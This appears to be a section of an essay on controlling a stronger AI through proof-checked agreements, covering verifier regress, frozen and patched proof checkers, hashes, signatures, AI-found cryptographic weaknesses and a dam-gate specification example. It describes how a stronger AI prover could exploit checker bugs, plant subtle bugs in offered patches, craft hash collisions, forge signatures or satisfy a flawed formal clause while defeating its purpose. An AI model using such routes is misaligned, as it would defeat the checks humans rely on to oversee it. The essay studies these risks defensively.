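*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, but says that current methods can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* from ARIA, a British government research agency, divides the programme's funding between the mathematical foundations and practical problems that existing methods can already address. An agreement that had to work today would be best limited to clauses about what a particular program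 may do.

### Every verifier needs a verifier

Even a clause about a single program depends on a checker, and somebody has to check the checker. Yampolskiy (2016) argues in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* that this never ends, because every verifier can make mistakes. Self-verification doesn't help, since a faulty program could wrongly approve itself. The last verifier is usually a person, and nobody knows how to verify a human mind. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking makes an error less likely but never gives certainty.

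*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the argument to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. It relies on Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will behave in some particular way. The supervising AI is also a program, so it has the same limit, and so does any supervisor added above it.

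Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle to an agreement enforced by proofs, because the verifier can refuse any program that arrives without a proof and so doesn't have to decide the safety of every program. It will turn away some safe programs, but the stronger prover can reduce their number by writing better proofs.

Each verifier in the series can also be simpler than the one before. The proofs about Signal run to millions of lines, while the C checker in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* has 803 lines and compiles to 3,900 instructions. A 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors. People can examine each of these more thoroughly than the one before. An AI that supervises another AI is about as complicated as the one it supervises, so a series of AI supervisors never gets easier to check.

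The series of verifiers still has to end somewhere. Yampolskiy's list includes an "axiomatically correct" verifier, which people accept without justification, as mathematicians accept an axiom. Parties to an agreement need such a stopping point, and each can accept it for its own reasons. In a warhead inspection, both sides can accept a dice roll or a processor from the 1970s without being certain of either.

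This reply keeps the idea of an agreement but gives up the guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted. It also works better against accidents than against an opponent. Yampolskiy writes that probabilistic methods may provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". That may hold for random errors, but a tenth check adds little if all ten share a flaw that the prover has found. Yampolskiy also asked whether a proof could contain an attack on the verifier examining it, and Hanson's and Kumar's files showed in 2026 that it could.

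### Freezing the tools

People could agree to use only checkers, compilers and processors that existed before the stronger AI did, and never to change them. The AI could not have tampered with genuine copies of these, just as it could not have tampered with an old second compiler used in Wheeler's test.

Freezing a tool also preserves its bugs, and the AI can study the unchanging target indefinitely. A Lean kernel frozen on 24 July 2026, the day before Kumar published the false Collatz disproof, would always accept that file, as would the old copy of nanoda. An older version of a tool is less likely to have been influenced by any AI, but an attacker has more published flaws to exploit. A sufficiently old copy of HOL Light, for example, would still allow Adams's renaming trick.

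If the original hardware for old software has worn out, people have to run the software on an emulator, a program that imitates the old machine. The emulator is new, and an AI may have helped to write it.

The alternative is to keep fixing bugs, but each fix gives the AI a chance to influence the checker. It could report a real bug and offer a repair that contains a less obvious one. It could also report the bugs it doesn't need and conceal the most useful one. AI helped expose all eight Lean errors, so developers can hardly refuse its help.

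People can accept the bug report without accepting the repair. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that a complete attack on a cipher is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it works. People can test a proof of False just as easily, by confirming that the checker accepts it, and then write the fix themselves.

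The verifier can also keep the frozen checker, run a patched one beside it, and accept a proof only if both accept it. Suppose there are three false proofs, A, B and C. A exploits a bug that people have fixed, B exploits one that nobody has reported, and C exploits one that the AI hid in the patch.

| False proof | Frozen checker | Patched checker | Result if both must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts | Rejects | Rejected |
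| B | Accepts | Accepts | Accepted |
| C | Rejects | Accepts | Rejected |

If a proof must pass both the frozen checker and the patched one, a malicious patch can block a valid proof, but it can't admit a false proof that the frozen checker would reject. The two checkers have to run on separate machines, or the patched one might interfere with the other. The verifier also can't accept proofs that use new features the frozen checker can't read. A false proof can still get through by exploiting an old bug that nobody has reported, so the prover's best plan is to look for one.

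### Hashes and signatures

People also have to know that a frozen tool is still the one they froze. They can calculate its hash with a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and compare the result with one they wrote down earlier. An attacker would need a different file with the same hash to replace the tool undetected. Finding one by guessing would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or more than 10⁵¹ years at a billion billion attempts a second.

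An attacker who writes both files has an easier task, because any two files with matching hashes will do. Finding such a pair by guessing takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, but a weakness in the hash function can make it take far fewer. Researchers have produced such pairs for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. An AI that supplied a patch could try to prepare a harmless version for people to read and a harmful one with the same hash. It could not do this to a tool that people finished before the AI existed.

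A hash written on paper is enough to verify a tool that never changes. Patches need digital signatures, because people have to confirm that each new file came from someone they authorised. The author signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who could work out the secret key from the public one could sign a harmful patch in the author's name.

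On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld the methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to resist future quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that a senior British official called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms in current use.

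SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, builds signatures entirely from hash functions. If the weaknesses don't affect it, they probably don't affect the common hash functions either. That would make frozen tools easier to trust but leave more doubt about older signatures.

The joint statement also says that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". So an old algorithm may still have a flaw that an AI could find, even if its age shows that nobody planted one for a later AI to use. The same is true of a frozen checker.

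These weaknesses also expose a gap in the argument for control by proof. Tegmark and Omohundro think it would be easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Suppose somebody proves that a computer installs only patches with a valid signature. If an AI learns to forge signatures, the theorem stays true, because the forged signature passes the test that defines "valid". Most proofs about cryptography assume that some problem is hard to solve, which can turn out to be false. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

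AI has also found attacks on newer signature schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum scheme that no production system used. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems like those behind ML-DSA, another of NIST's standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) notes that some systems already use ML-DSA to sign software, but recommends no immediate change. CIRG estimates that breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA with this attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, but expects the attack to improve.

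Cryptographers therefore advise against making the cryptography permanent. CIRG recommends systems whose schemes people can replace quickly, and hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. A patch with a hybrid signature is safe as long as either scheme remains unbroken. *Cryptographic agility* (2026), from Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, says that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. DiMolfetta's *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

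People can follow this advice and still keep a frozen checker, as long as the cryptography is in a separate program. They can record the checker's hash with a newer function before the old one fails. They can check the smallest tools without cryptography. For example, the 357-byte hex0 seed fits on one sheet of paper as 714 hexadecimal digits, which a person can compare with the stored file by eye.

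### Equipment in another country

Tegmark and Omohundro want a worldwide standard under which powerful chips run only programs that have an acceptable proof. Two rival countries could agree on the formal rule and each check proofs on its own computers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly says that proof certificates could help parties cooperate with minimal trust.

But the chips that enforce the rule would be in the other country's data centres. A certificate shows that a program obeys the rule, not that the data centre runs only that program. To check that, each country would have to trust equipment that its rival owns and guards, as in a warhead inspection. A country might also accept a chip that enforces the treaty and still suspect that the chip could shut down the data centre in a crisis, as in the argument over Nvidia's H20.

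Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that the system's security depends on the hardware that checks the proofs. They suggest sensors for temperature, radiation, movement and electric fields, and chips that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. They add that an attacker could deliberately trigger such defences to disable the equipment. They list provable tamper detection and reliable sensors as problems for future research.

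### One clause and what it leaves to trust

Suppose people let an AI rewrite the program that controls the gates of a dam. They are afraid of a sudden flood downstream, so one clause says that the program must never order the gates to open by more than 50 centimetres in any ten minutes. Somebody writes this formally as:

```
for every time t:
    opening(t + 10 minutes) − opening(t) ≤ 50 cm
```

The formula looks right, but it compares only moments exactly ten minutes apart. A program could obey it by opening the gates for one minute in every ten and shutting them in between:

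| Minute | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 50 cm | 100 cm | 150 cm | 200 cm | 250 cm | 300 cm |

Each opening is 50 centimetres wider than the one ten minutes earlier, so the formula holds. But at minute 60 the gates go from shut to three metres open at once, which is exactly what the clause was meant to prevent. The AI could supply a valid proof, and every checker would be right to accept it. The corrected formula covers every shorter interval too:

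```
for every time t and every delay d up to 10 minutes:
    opening(t + d) − opening(t) ≤ 50 cm
```

The next table assumes that people found this mistake and took most of the precautions available to them.

| Component | Who made it | How people checked it | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal clause | People, without AI advice | Two teams read it and tried to break it | It forbids every dangerous pattern |
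| Logic and axioms | Mathematicians, over about a century | Long use and proofs from stronger assumptions | The axioms are consistent |
| Two checkers | Different authors, one version frozen and one patched | Several people read both | No false proof passes both |
| Compilers | People, before the AI existed | Rebuilt them from a readable seed and compared the results | No old bug helps the prover |
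| Checking computers | Makers in two rival countries | Ran each proof on both and imaged spare chips | The chips share no hidden trigger |
| Stored copies | Two separate archives | Compared them byte by byte | Nobody altered both archives |
| Model of the dam's processor | People, from the maker's manual | Compared it with the real chip on test programs | The chip also matches in untested cases |
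| Loader, which installs the program | People | Read the installed program back and compared it with the one in the proof | The device reports its contents honestly |
| Gates and motors | Engineers | Regular inspections | The gates move as the program orders |

Precautions help more in some rows than in others. A second checker or computer adds protection because a false proof has to pass both, but there is only one formal clause and one set of gates. The formal clause probably leaves the most to trust, since a mistake there can cause harm without the AI breaking anything. Even the corrected formula lets the gates open by three metres in an hour if they open gradually. An hourly limit could prevent this, but it might also stop the program from releasing water fast enough to save the dam in a storm.

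If each of the nine rows had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance of at least one would be about 9 per cent. This rough estimate covers only accidental flaws. A stronger prover would look for the weakest row, and several rows are subject to the limits on what people can find by reading code.

### What the AI would have to trust

An AI that is a party to the agreement also takes risks. The checker might reject the AI's proof even if it is valid, since a soundness theorem such as con-leche's doesn't guarantee that the checker will accept every valid proof.

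If people keep one checker secret to make its bugs harder to find, the AI can't know in advance whether a valid proof will pass. People could also refuse a proof for some other reason and blame the secret checker. As one compromise, a third party that both sides accept could run the secret checker and explain any refusal.

The agreement would also have to name the exact checkers that decide whether a proof is valid. Yampolskiy notes that a theorem confirmed by one verifier might not pass another. Freezing the checker prevents people from changing what counts as a proof after the AI has done the work. Patches to the checker can change what counts, so the agreement needs rules for who may approve them. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that secure hardware enforce formal rules for changing other rules, such as a voting procedure.

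No proof can show that people will keep their promises. If they offer the AI more computing time in return for a safe program, a device could release it automatically once the checker accepts the proof, but people own the device and can switch it off. An AI running on their computers sees only the data they give it, so it may be unable to tell whether its proof reached the real checker or whether the exchange was a test. It would also depend on signatures to confirm that an instruction came from the people who made the agreement, and another AI might be able to forge those signatures.
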